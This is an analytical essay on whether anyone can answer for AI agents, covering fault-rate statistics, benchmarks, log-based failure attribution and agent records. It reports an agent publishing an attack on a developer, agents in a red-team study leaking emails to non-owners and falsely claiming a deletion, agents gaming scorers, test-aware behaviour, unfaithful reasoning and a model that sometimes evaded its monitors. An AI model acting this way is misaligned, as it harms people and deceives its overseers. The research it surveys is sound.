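Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Part of his evidence is the account's activity, which he reconstructed from public records. The account worked day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Nobody has verified the operator's story, and it may never be possible to verify it. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reports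 that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which probably destroyed the history of the file.

A human was at fault in all three scenarios. The operator was obviously at fault if they ordered the attack or wrote it. If the agent acted alone, the operator had still let it publish about real people without review, discouraged it from asking questions, and kept it running for days after the harm. They might not have foreseen this particular post, but they had given the agent a blog and told it never to back down, so they could have expected trouble. Even the careful version of Matthias's argument, which excuses people for what they could not control, hardly excuses an operator who could have switched the agent off.

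The agent's account posted its own argument against blaming the operator, which was that a boss can dismiss a bad employee but an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. The operator deleted the agent's server, which largely refutes the claim that operators can do so little.

### What 17 out of 20 means

Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in the OpenClaw case. Hundreds of people had contributed to the software, no designated owner answered for it, and its licence disclaimed all liability. There was no central switch to stop every copy. The attack appeared too quickly for any human supervisor to intervene, and the agent's human-sounding name and biography left onlookers with nobody else to blame. The researchers did not detect the other three conditions: people deferring too readily to the AI, talk of AI as too complex to govern, and pressure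 to make a profit.

The number is hard to interpret without a comparison. At least five of the answers would probably be the same for the retailer's refund agent. It is not a legal or natural person, it can't experience consequences, nobody can fully explain its outputs, and humans can't keep up with it. Yet the retailer can appear in court and pay for the coat. Air Canada's chatbot, like OpenClaw, was not a person, but Jake Moffatt still got his money. The questions therefore mix features of nearly all AI systems with those that made this case unusual, above all the missing owner.

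Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one system, which they chose partly for its autonomy, and that they had designed the interviews for a different purpose. They also note that they had no access to private records, so they may have missed a condition that was present. They suggest trying the questions on medical devices and credit scoring, where regulation is stricter. That would be a useful test, because if a well-run hospital system also scored about 15, the total would be a poor guide to whether anyone could answer for a system.

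Their claim of impossibility is also more qualified than the phrase "regardless of effort" suggests. They place the conditions on a scale. Organisations can solve the problems at one end with existing measures, such as deciding who is responsible for what. Most conditions lie in the middle and require new rules or different incentives. No arrangement can fix the conditions at the far end because, in their view, an AI system can't experience punishment or remorse. Even there, the law can make a human or a company liable.

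Nguyen and colleagues consider accountability impossible within an arrangement that stays as it is. This is true, but nearly by definition. If nobody can find the owner, and nothing changes to make that possible, the owner can't answer. Trying to change the arrangement still counts as effort, and they accept that it could succeed for most of the 20 conditions.

### Accountability sinks

Some organisations may not want the arrangement to change. Nguyen and colleagues take the term "accountability sink" from Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). It means a system, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, whose structure absorbs blame so that nobody can identify who should answer. The retailer could create one quite easily by letting its telephone staff see the agent's refusals but not reverse them. Customers would complain to people who couldn't help, and the manager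 who set the cost target would never hear from them.

Vesa and Tienari go further and accuse organisations of exploiting the absence of accountability as a strategic resource. Nguyen and colleagues also draw on their 2022 article. On this account, a company describes its AI as objective and independent of human influence in order to protect itself from the consequences of what the AI does. One of the interviewees called this "accountability washing". Another said that start-ups care little about accountability because large companies get most of the market's attention.

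The evidence for a deliberate strategy is weak. In the academic papers, Nguyen and colleagues coded 27 passages about language that shields companies by presenting AI as inevitable or ungovernable, but they coded only 4 in the interviews. Practitioners may fail to notice such language because they hear it every day, or scholars may overestimate it. Pressure to put profit first came up often in both, with 23 passages in the papers and 20 in the interviews. These counts show how often people raised a subject, not how common the practice is. OpenClaw is a poor example of either condition, since it is a free project and the researchers detected neither one there. Air Canada's failed attempt to avoid liability for its own chatbot is a better example of a deliberate strategy.

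A company can benefit from a sink it did not plan. The retailer, for example, saves money whenever a customer gives up. But if organisations maintain sinks because they profit from them, they could presumably stop, which is a reason to doubt that accountability is impossible. Matthias seems to have moved towards this view. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks that anyone who wants to close the gap has to confront big firms such as Google and Apple, along with wealthy people who can break rules without consequence.

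### A missing owner

In the Shambaugh case, someone could probably have answered for the agent if the rules had required an identifiable owner. GitHub, the website where the agent proposed its code, already holds the person who registers an automated account responsible for what the account does, but Shambaugh still did not know who that person was. He wants policies for identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and he wants platforms to have a duty to enforce them. Under such rules, he might have learned the operator's name in a day, and the operator might have read the agent's posts before they appeared.

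An owner requirement would have drawbacks. Many people contribute to open-source software under pseudonyms, sometimes for good reasons, and a platform that had to rule out hidden agents might have to check everyone's identity. It could limit the harm by keeping names confidential until somebody had a serious complaint. People could also evade the rule, because anyone can run OpenClaw on a home computer and present it as a human. But an agent needs accounts, servers and usually a commercial model to do much in public, so someone could check at several points. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that it is often unclear where one agent ends and another begins, so the requirement would also have to define what the identifier identifies.

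Some cases would remain. AI Frontiers warns that agents with no human behind them might run on poorly monitored computers, leaving their victims no recourse. Leibo and colleagues want a fund registered to the agent for such cases. A careful owner may also face a failure that nobody could have predicted. The forum will then find someone to explain the failure and repair the damage, but nobody to blame.

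How much that matters depends on the harm. The customer with the refused coat has probably lost nothing important if she gets her money, an explanation and a corrected policy, even if no one was at fault. Money and an explanation would not be enough for the soldiers in Sparrow's example, and his remedy of not deploying the machine is more persuasive there. Nguyen and colleagues likewise list restricted deployment among the options when accountability can't be restored. Before using an agent that could kill a patient, a hospital should therefore ask who would answer for the death and whether that person could have stopped it.

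## Can performance be measured across millions of actions?

The comparison between the clerks and the agent assumed that somebody knew how often each of them got a refund wrong. In practice, the retailer would have to measure those error rates, and so would anyone who wanted to challenge it. Measurement matters most to people who want to judge an agent's conduct by a standard of its own, because a limit of one fault in 10,000 decisions is useless if nobody can tell whether the agent meets it. The other positions depend less on measurement. Jake Moffatt got his money from Air Canada without anyone knowing how often its chatbot was wrong, and if an agent's owner is missing, a low error rate doesn't solve that problem.

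### Ten faults a day

At a rate of 1 fault in 10,000 decisions, the refund agent makes 10 faults a day in its 100,000 decisions. Suppose the retailer has staff check a random 1% of these decisions, or 1,000 a day. They would find about three faults a month on average, and six if the fault rate doubled. But four faults in a month would not be unusual at either rate, since the chance is 17% at the old rate and 13% at the new one.

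The reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one correct decision in 1,000 as a fault, they report about one false fault a day, and only one in eleven of the faults they report is real. Checking each reported fault a second time solves this with little extra work, but it doesn't find the faults the reviewers missed.

Now suppose the reviewers find no faults at all. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out what this proves. Let *p* be the agent's true fault rate, and assume that the cases are independent, so that a fault in one makes a fault in another no more likely. The chance that *n* cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

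(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. To show that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000, the retailer needs to review about 30,000 cases and find no faults, which takes a month at 1,000 a day.

An agent that only just meets the standard will nearly always fail this test.

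| True fault rate | Average faults in 30,000 cases | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |

The agent has to be about ten times better than the standard requires for the retailer to have a good chance of proving that it complies. If the reviewers find one fault, the retailer needs about 47,000 cases containing only that fault to reach the same bound. If they find three faults in 30,000 cases, neither the retailer nor a critic can prove whether the agent complies, so the burden of proof matters as much as the number in the standard.

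### When copies fail together

Copies of one model that all read the same policy sheet probably don't make errors independently. Suppose reviewers take cases in batches of *m*, and the cases in each batch share some circumstance, such as a product or a special offer. Let *r* be the correlation between faults in two cases from the same batch. When faults are rare, *r* is roughly the chance that a second case in the batch is wrong, given that the first is.

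If each case has variance σ², the total for *m* independent cases has variance *m*σ². Correlation adds *r*σ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, which multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and they divide the sample size by it to estimate how many independent cases would give the same information. With *m* = 100 and *r* = 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the 30,000 cases are as informative as about 2,750 independent ones. The upper bound rises to about 11 faults in 10,000.

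This makes sense because 30,000 cases in batches of 100 are only 300 batches. Suppose one batch in 100 involves an ambiguity that makes the agent get ten of its hundred decisions wrong. The overall fault rate is then 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, but there is still a 5% chance that none of the 300 batches is a bad one. (The division is only approximate for rare faults, and the loss can be smaller if the faults bunch in some other way.)

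The retailer can reduce the problem by spreading its sample across more batches. Ten cases from each of 3,000 batches have a design effect of only 1.9, so the 30,000 cases are as informative as nearly 16,000 independent ones. A random sample of all last month's decisions needs no correction if the retailer only wants to know last month's fault rate. But it usually wants to know about next month too, when customers will bring circumstances that weren't in the sample. If the marketing team rewrites the returns promise on the website tomorrow, the agent may start refusing 2,000 valid requests a day. The 1% sample would contain about 20 of them on the first day, so the retailer would catch the problem quickly, but a clean record up to then would not have helped predict it.

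A clean record also provides no evidence about *r*, because there are no faults to compare. The retailer could learn more by varying the wording of its policy in tests and checking whether the decisions go wrong together.

Running the same 1,000 old cases 30 times measures how consistent an agent is, although it does not produce 30,000 independent cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency over repeated attempts as separate from average success. For example, one agent might wrongly refuse the same ten customers in every run, while another might refuse a different ten each time. Both have the same error rate, but an engineer can probably find the fault in the first, while the second is treating customers arbitrarily.

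### A new version restarts the count

The 30,000 cases are evidence about the version of the agent that decided them. An update can change the agent's behaviour in ways nobody intended. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's own specification. A more capable model can also be worse at a particular job. The blogger thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest Astra model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but a retailer would want to check it before switching.

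If the developer updates the model every month, the retailer's agent is replaced just as the retailer finishes proving that it is good enough. The retailer can ask to stay on a fixed version, but developers withdraw old ones. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, moved to a new set of tasks, it re-estimated the performance of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

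The retailer can still run the new version on the 30,000 old cases, whose right answers it already knows, and have staff examine only the decisions that changed. This takes much less work than reviewing new cases, and it would catch an update that broke something the old version did well, but not a new weakness that none of the old cases involves. The retailer also cannot simply add the old clean cases to the new ones in the formula, because that assumes the update changed nothing important.

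### Two hundred million miles

Driving provides the best evidence of what measurement on this scale requires. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock concluded that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. The lower end follows from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the death rate for human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that RAND used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives about 275 million miles without a death. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove safety before release.

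Waymo got its miles by deploying its cars, which had driven more than 220 million by March 2026 (Quartz, 2026). That is slightly too few to show a death rate below RAND's benchmark, but plenty to assess more common crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to Human Progress's summary, the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers and 92% fewer involving pedestrians.

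The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has since made its own comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (Carrier Management, 2026). Chance could move a count of 64 by about a quarter in either direction, which is too little to explain the difference.

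The average hides large differences between cities, though. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers injury rates because fewer people are on board. It also notes that Waymo did not use freeways in the study period, so the figures don't cover the kind of road where construction-zone failures got its cars banned in California.

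IIHS also had to decide which crashes to count. Companies must report even trivial bumps, which human drivers often don't report, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They considered only 22% of the crashes reportable. According to the Inquirer, the researchers warn that this method can't continue as fleets grow, and they want a national system for reporting crashes and mileage.

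Counting insurance claims avoids some of these judgments. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with driver-assistance systems.

Several imperfect methods all indicate that Waymo's cars crash less in the places where they have driven most. Refund agents are harder to study because their mistakes are less visible than a damaged car. When a customer accepts a wrong refusal, there is no sign of the mistake, so a retailer that counts only complaints will underestimate the fault rate.

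### Half the time, or four times in five

The best-known measure for agents that write software is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a human expert needs for a task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it is expected to complete 80% of the time.

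*tdko's Shortform* (2025) quotes METR figures that put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* interprets METR's data as showing that the 50% horizon stays a roughly constant multiple of the 80% horizon as models improve. A headline about agents doing two-hour tasks therefore refers to tasks that they fail half the time.

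Neither figure comes close to the refund standard. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of a task's length. On the curve through GPT-5's two points, success reaches 99% for tasks that take a person about half a minute and 99.99% for tasks that take a tenth of a second. These are not reliable predictions, because they extrapolate far beyond the success rates that METR reports, and newer models are much better. But METR's suite of over a hundred tasks is far too small to test such rates directly. Even success at 300 independent tasks would show only that an agent's failure rate was below about 1%.

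Measurements have become less precise as models have improved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long a person would need for them. As of October 2026, METR had published no 80% figure for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Metavert. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, adds in its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

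### Do models follow their own specifications?

A forum that uses the developer's specification as a minimum standard needs a test of whether the model follows it. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write prompts for each statement in a specification, then asked the developer's own model whether its answers complied. They reasoned that a model should at least follow its developer's rules by its own judgment. By this measure, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's result deserves less weight because the test used rules written for Sparrow, an older research chatbot, and Chan says in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply.

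Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so these percentages don't describe ordinary conversations. Some of the failures are also questionable. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, which might have saved a life, because OpenAI's specification called for a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule.

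OpenAI has since published its own test. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. They used 596 prompts, each with a short note on what would count as compliance, and a model graded the responses. They warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. The test covers simple text conversations, so it provides little evidence about agents that use tools.

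Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, put more pressure on the models by writing four prompts for each rule, ranging from a direct request to an adversarial one. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's firmest rules in response to 58 of 160 prompts, although OpenAI had released that version 16 months before the edition of the specification they used. They also gave half of the prompts to the newer GPT-5.5. On that half, GPT-5.5 broke the rules 32% of the time and GPT-4o 42%.

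In 88 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the firmest rules set by its developer, Anthropic. By the rule of three, that implies a failure rate below about 3%. But the prompts covered only 22 rules, with four prompts for each, and if a model that fails one prompt about a rule tends to fail the others too, the upper bound could be as high as 13%.

Rhodes and Singer also had models from two other companies grade some of the same answers. GPT-4o's failure rate on the firmest rules was 35% with the original judge, and 22.5% and 42.5% with the others. One model's overall score varied by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. Such tests therefore show fairly well which model follows rules better. But a performance standard sets a level, and a retailer doesn't meet it just by having a better agent than its rivals.

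Outsiders also can't tell which version of a specification a model should have followed. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) notes that models and specifications change on separate schedules, and that the version used to train a given model is unknown.

The Aithos Foundation tested agents at work in simulated offices with email, customer records and telephones. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that the agents obeyed European law in 31% of runs, and in 44% when the instructions included the relevant law and examples of what not to do. The agents also broke their own developers' usage policies, in 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 79% for Grok 4.3.

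A reader of the post objected that in these scenarios the deployer also tells the agent to do the illegal thing, which may make the results less alarming than they sound. In one scenario, an executive wants an assistant to book a dentist's appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. The test measures how agents handle conflicting orders, which is useful because one department may well contradict another, but it doesn't measure how often an agent breaks the law when nobody has asked it to.

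### Tests and ordinary work

Test designers prefer tasks that a program can mark, but much real work can't be marked that way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's charts suggest. People may hand over harder and messier work as agents improve, which would make the agents look less capable in this comparison, but a deployer still needs to know how they perform on the work it gives them.

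Performance also depends on the software around a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one set of supporting software and 62.7% with a neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A retailer that buys the model because of the higher score and connects it to an old order database has built a system that nobody has tested.

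Agents sometimes satisfy a scoring program without properly doing the work. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate for this reason. A refund agent could likewise pass a test that checks whether it cited the policy, even if it cited the wrong clause.

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Chan expects this to become a bigger problem as models get better at recognising their situation. A model trained on many test-like examples could have learned to be more careful with them, without any wish to deceive. Chan recommends that developers also publish results from after deployment. For the retailer, the best protection is to choose cases for review only after the agent has decided them, so that it can't single out the reviewed cases for special care.

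### Settling a dispute

Suppose a regulator has set a limit of 1 fault in 10,000. The retailer says its agent meets the limit, and a consumer group says the true rate is twice that. Before anyone looks at the results, the two sides would have to agree on the period, the version of the agent, and what counts as a fault, including whether 30 days are counted from the order or from delivery. Someone independent of both would then draw completed decisions at random from the whole period. Two reviewers would decide each case without seeing the agent's answer, and a third would settle any disagreements.

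The sample would have to be large. In 180,000 cases, the reviewers should find about 18 faults if the retailer is right and 36 if the consumer group is. If the two sides agree that 25 or fewer faults count as compliance, each faces less than a 5% chance of losing when its own figure is correct. The agent makes that many decisions in under two days, but the reviewers would have an enormous amount to read, and their result would apply only to the version they tested.

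A narrower accusation can be tested with far fewer decisions. If the consumer group says that customers who write in Portuguese face a fault rate of 1 in 200, the reviewers need to check only about 1,000 decisions in Portuguese. They should find about five faults if the group is right, but if the agent meets the limit in that language, the chance of finding two or more is less than 1%. The group would have to name the language in advance, though, because if it tested 50 languages this way, it would have about a one-in-five chance of wrongly accusing the retailer over at least one of them.

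## Can anyone establish what an agent did and why?

After reviewers find a wrong decision, somebody has to work out how it came about. The explanation matters most to people who want agents to answer for themselves, because an agent's account is worth hearing only if it is true. People who would hold the retailer responsible, or judge the agent by an external standard, mainly need to know what it did and on whose instructions. The tribunal found for Jake Moffatt without learning why the chatbot was wrong. But if nobody can reconstruct even what an agent did, the claim that sometimes nobody can answer for it becomes much stronger.

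Good records can usually establish what an agent did. Finding the step where the work went wrong is harder, and the agent's own explanation is the least reliable evidence.

### A refund for the wrong item

Suppose a customer buys a €180 coat and a €40 scarf in one order and returns the scarf. The retailer splits the work among three agents. A reading agent summarises the customer's message, a deciding agent approves or refuses the refund, and a paying agent sends the money. The reading agent writes "item from order 5512 returned" without naming the item. The deciding agent approves €180 for the coat, and the paying agent pays it. The customer says nothing, and the retailer's accountant notices the overpayment a month later.

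*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes most of the records she would need. An agent identifier is a label that accompanies an agent's messages and requests. It may show only that an agent was involved, or it may show which one. It can also come with an "agent card" listing details such as the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. In a payment request, the identifier could be an extra line of text that anyone could copy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that cryptographic checks may be necessary to confirm where an agent comes from.

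An activity log records what went into the agent and what came out. The deployer can log everything, while a payment provider can log only the requests that reach it. The provider's log is still valuable because the deployer can't edit it.

A proof of authorisation shows that the agent had permission to act from someone entitled to give it. For example, the head of customer service could digitally sign a statement that the paying agent may refund up to €200 per item until the end of the year. The signature lets the payment provider check who issued the statement and whether anyone has changed it since.

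| What the accountant wants to know | Where she looks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Who let the agent pay refunds, and up to what amount? | Signed authorisation | The head of customer service, up to €200 |
| Which agent and which version sent the money? | Identifier and agent card | The paying agent, September version |
| What did the customer ask for? | Retailer's log of inputs | A refund for the scarf |
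| What did the agents tell each other? | Retailer's log of outputs | A summary that doesn't name the item |
| Did the money leave, and where did it go? | Payment provider's log | €180, to the customer's card |
| Why did the deciding agent choose the coat? | Nowhere | Nothing |

The agent had authority to pay the €180 refund because the amount is below its limit, but this does not prove that the retailer owed the refund.

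The last row is empty because these records were not designed to provide that information. Chan and colleagues distinguish visibility, meaning information about where, why and how agents are used, and by whom, from explainability, meaning why a system produced a particular output. *Governing AI Agents* similarly notes that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, which makes agents easier to follow than human employees in some ways, although they remain black boxes.

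### Gaps in the records

A complete log of the refund agents' actions also records what thousands of customers bought, returned and complained about. Businesses often don't want an AI company to keep such data, and Chan and colleagues found that some providers already offered to store nothing or to delete logs after a while. Google's no-logging option at the time still kept logs for 72 hours. Under such terms, the accountant who noticed the overpayment after a month would have to rely on the retailer's own copy. Chan and colleagues suggest matching the detail of the logs to the risk of the task, and requiring investigators to show a compelling need before they see records that identify a person. They also warn that some harms appear so late that logs may have to be kept after the agent is gone.

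Other gaps come from the way people run agents. An agent can start other agents to do parts of its work, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no way to tell when one had done so. Their measures work best when a company runs the agent for its users. The person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh ran it privately and later deleted the server.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on identity and permissions for AI agents. It announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The law firm Pillsbury describes a related project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, which asked for comments by 2 April on how to authenticate agents, define their permissions and enforce them. The project may lead to a demonstration of how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. None of this is binding, though regulators and buyers often follow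 NIST's frameworks. NIST's work would help with the first two rows of the accountant's table, but it would not necessarily prevent a retailer from paying €180 for a scarf.

To judge an agent's actions, an investigator may need to know who had permission to instruct it. In the experiments in *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran on OpenClaw software and had email accounts, files and chat channels. The agents obeyed most requests from people who were not their owners. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. A log of this exchange would look ordinary to an investigator who had no record of who was entitled to ask for the emails.

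### Finding the decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a test for the cause of a failure. They look for a decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and take the earliest if there are several. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, all but one of which were assembled by a program. Three experts labelled each failure with the agent and the step responsible. This took them 84 hours, or a little under half an hour per failure, and they were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

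Zhang and colleagues asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to do the same job in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log and named the agent and the step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, it picked which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this with that half until one step remained. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, and reading step by step was best for finding the exact step. Even the best method found the right step only slightly more often than guessing, and on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found it.

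The results were poor partly because the logs contained what the agents wrote but not what they had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 cases nobody could reliably find the cause from such logs. They therefore built a new set of 220 failures with complete logs, including the instructions and tool results. In the scarf case, the accountant needs the customer's message as well as the summary to tell whether the agent or the customer left out the item.

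Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, improved the search method with a program that first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows each suspicious step forwards and backwards to see what it affected. In one example, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, but another overlooked a film in it at step 16, so the total at step 19 was five instead of six. The program correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

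| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's failures, random guessing | 21% | 12% |
| Zhang's failures, best method of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zhang's failures, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen's failures, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen's failures, complete logs | 66% | 30% |

Deng and colleagues calculated their averages slightly differently from Zhang and colleagues, but the improvement is clearly real. Most of the improvement in finding the step came from the method. When they gave the same newer model the whole log, it found the right step 17.9% of the time. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

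Reported accuracy is much higher for errors that researchers planted. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program on examples from a benchmark of planted errors, and it found the right step in 91% of other cases from that benchmark. On Zhang's natural failures, it found the right step in 45% of cases for automatically assembled systems and 33% for the hand-built one. Planted errors may be easier to spot, or the program may have learned patterns specific to that benchmark. The lower figures are a better guide to what a retailer should expect.

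A method that finds the step about half the time is useful to engineers, who can look for patterns over many failures. Even Zhang's simple methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system made the most decisive errors. But finding the step about half the time is not good enough for a forum that has to judge a single payment. The experts took half an hour per failure, so if the refund agents commit ten faults a day and reviewers find all of them, one person could investigate every case in about five hours. The retailer therefore has little excuse for leaving serious cases to a program.

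### Which mistake counts

Two agents could have prevented the overpayment. The refund would have been €40 if the reading agent had named the scarf, or if the deciding agent had looked up the return in the warehouse records. Under Zhang's definition, the reading agent made the decisive error because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the deciding agent, because under their rule, if a later agent has the job of checking, the task can still succeed until that agent fails to check.

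Zhang's rule suits an engineer who wants to know where the trouble began, and Chen's is closer to a court's or manager's question of who failed to do their job. A program can therefore find a real cause and still score badly on these tests because the rule selects a different one. Experts also disagree about which agent and step were at fault. When Chen's annotators first labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

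*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure usually has several defensible explanations. It found that models perform well when they give several answers and the scoring allows for the views of several experts. Accepting several explanations seems right for repairs, since the retailer can fix both agents. A forum can also use a list of possible causes to decide what to ask about. To go further, it needs to know which agent was supposed to check what, and the retailer had to decide that before the refund.

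The tests of Zhang and Chen are also limited because the right answer is always a part of the agent system. This matters more for accountability than for engineering. When the agent refused the €180 coat, the underlying cause was the retailer's misleading policy sheet, but a program that had to choose among agents would have blamed the one that read the sheet. Nissenbaum complained that people blame the computer to hide their own part in a failure, and an automatic investigation could hide their part without anyone intending it.

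### An email that was still there

An investigator can also ask the agent, but *Agents of Chaos* gives a good reason to check the answer. A researcher told an agent called Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the whole email account, and the researcher agreed. Ash reported that it had reset the account and that the secret was gone, but it had erased only its own local email setup, which cut it off from its mail. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there.

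The false report then spread. Ash published a post about the incident, and another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting confidential information without authorisation. Ash had not deleted the email, and the researcher had sent it the secret voluntarily. The two agents' statements agreed, so an investigator who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the email had been deleted.

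Another agent, Jarvis, left out emails when somebody asked for all those from a 12-hour period. It first listed six. When asked to check, it listed 18 and explained the difference. The first list looked complete, and without access to the mailbox, the person would have had no reason to doubt it.

The researchers were looking for failures and didn't try to measure how often they occur, so these cases aren't evidence of how honest agents usually are. They do show that a claim about the outside world is often easy to check. Ash's owner only needed to open the mailbox, and the retailer's accountant can ask the payment provider.

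Responsibility can be disputed even when what the agent did is known. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for its owner's social security number, but later disclosed an email that contained it. *Agents of Chaos* asks whether the person who requested the emails is responsible or whoever built the agent without enough protection, and leaves the question open. Better evidence would not settle it, because the researchers already had the whole conversation, and a log doesn't determine who had a duty to prevent the disclosure.

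### Reasons in writing

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can write down one reason and act on another, so this text may not tell a manager the real reason for a decision, even though the model wrote it before the decision rather than after a complaint.

Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

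These models are old now, and the test was hard because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR later tried hints so complicated that the models had to work them out in writing, and the reasoning then nearly always revealed that they had used the hints. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence for difficult tasks than for easy ones, such as choosing between a coat and a scarf.

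The chain of thought may also become worse evidence as models change. In 2025, OpenAI researchers were among those who described it as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

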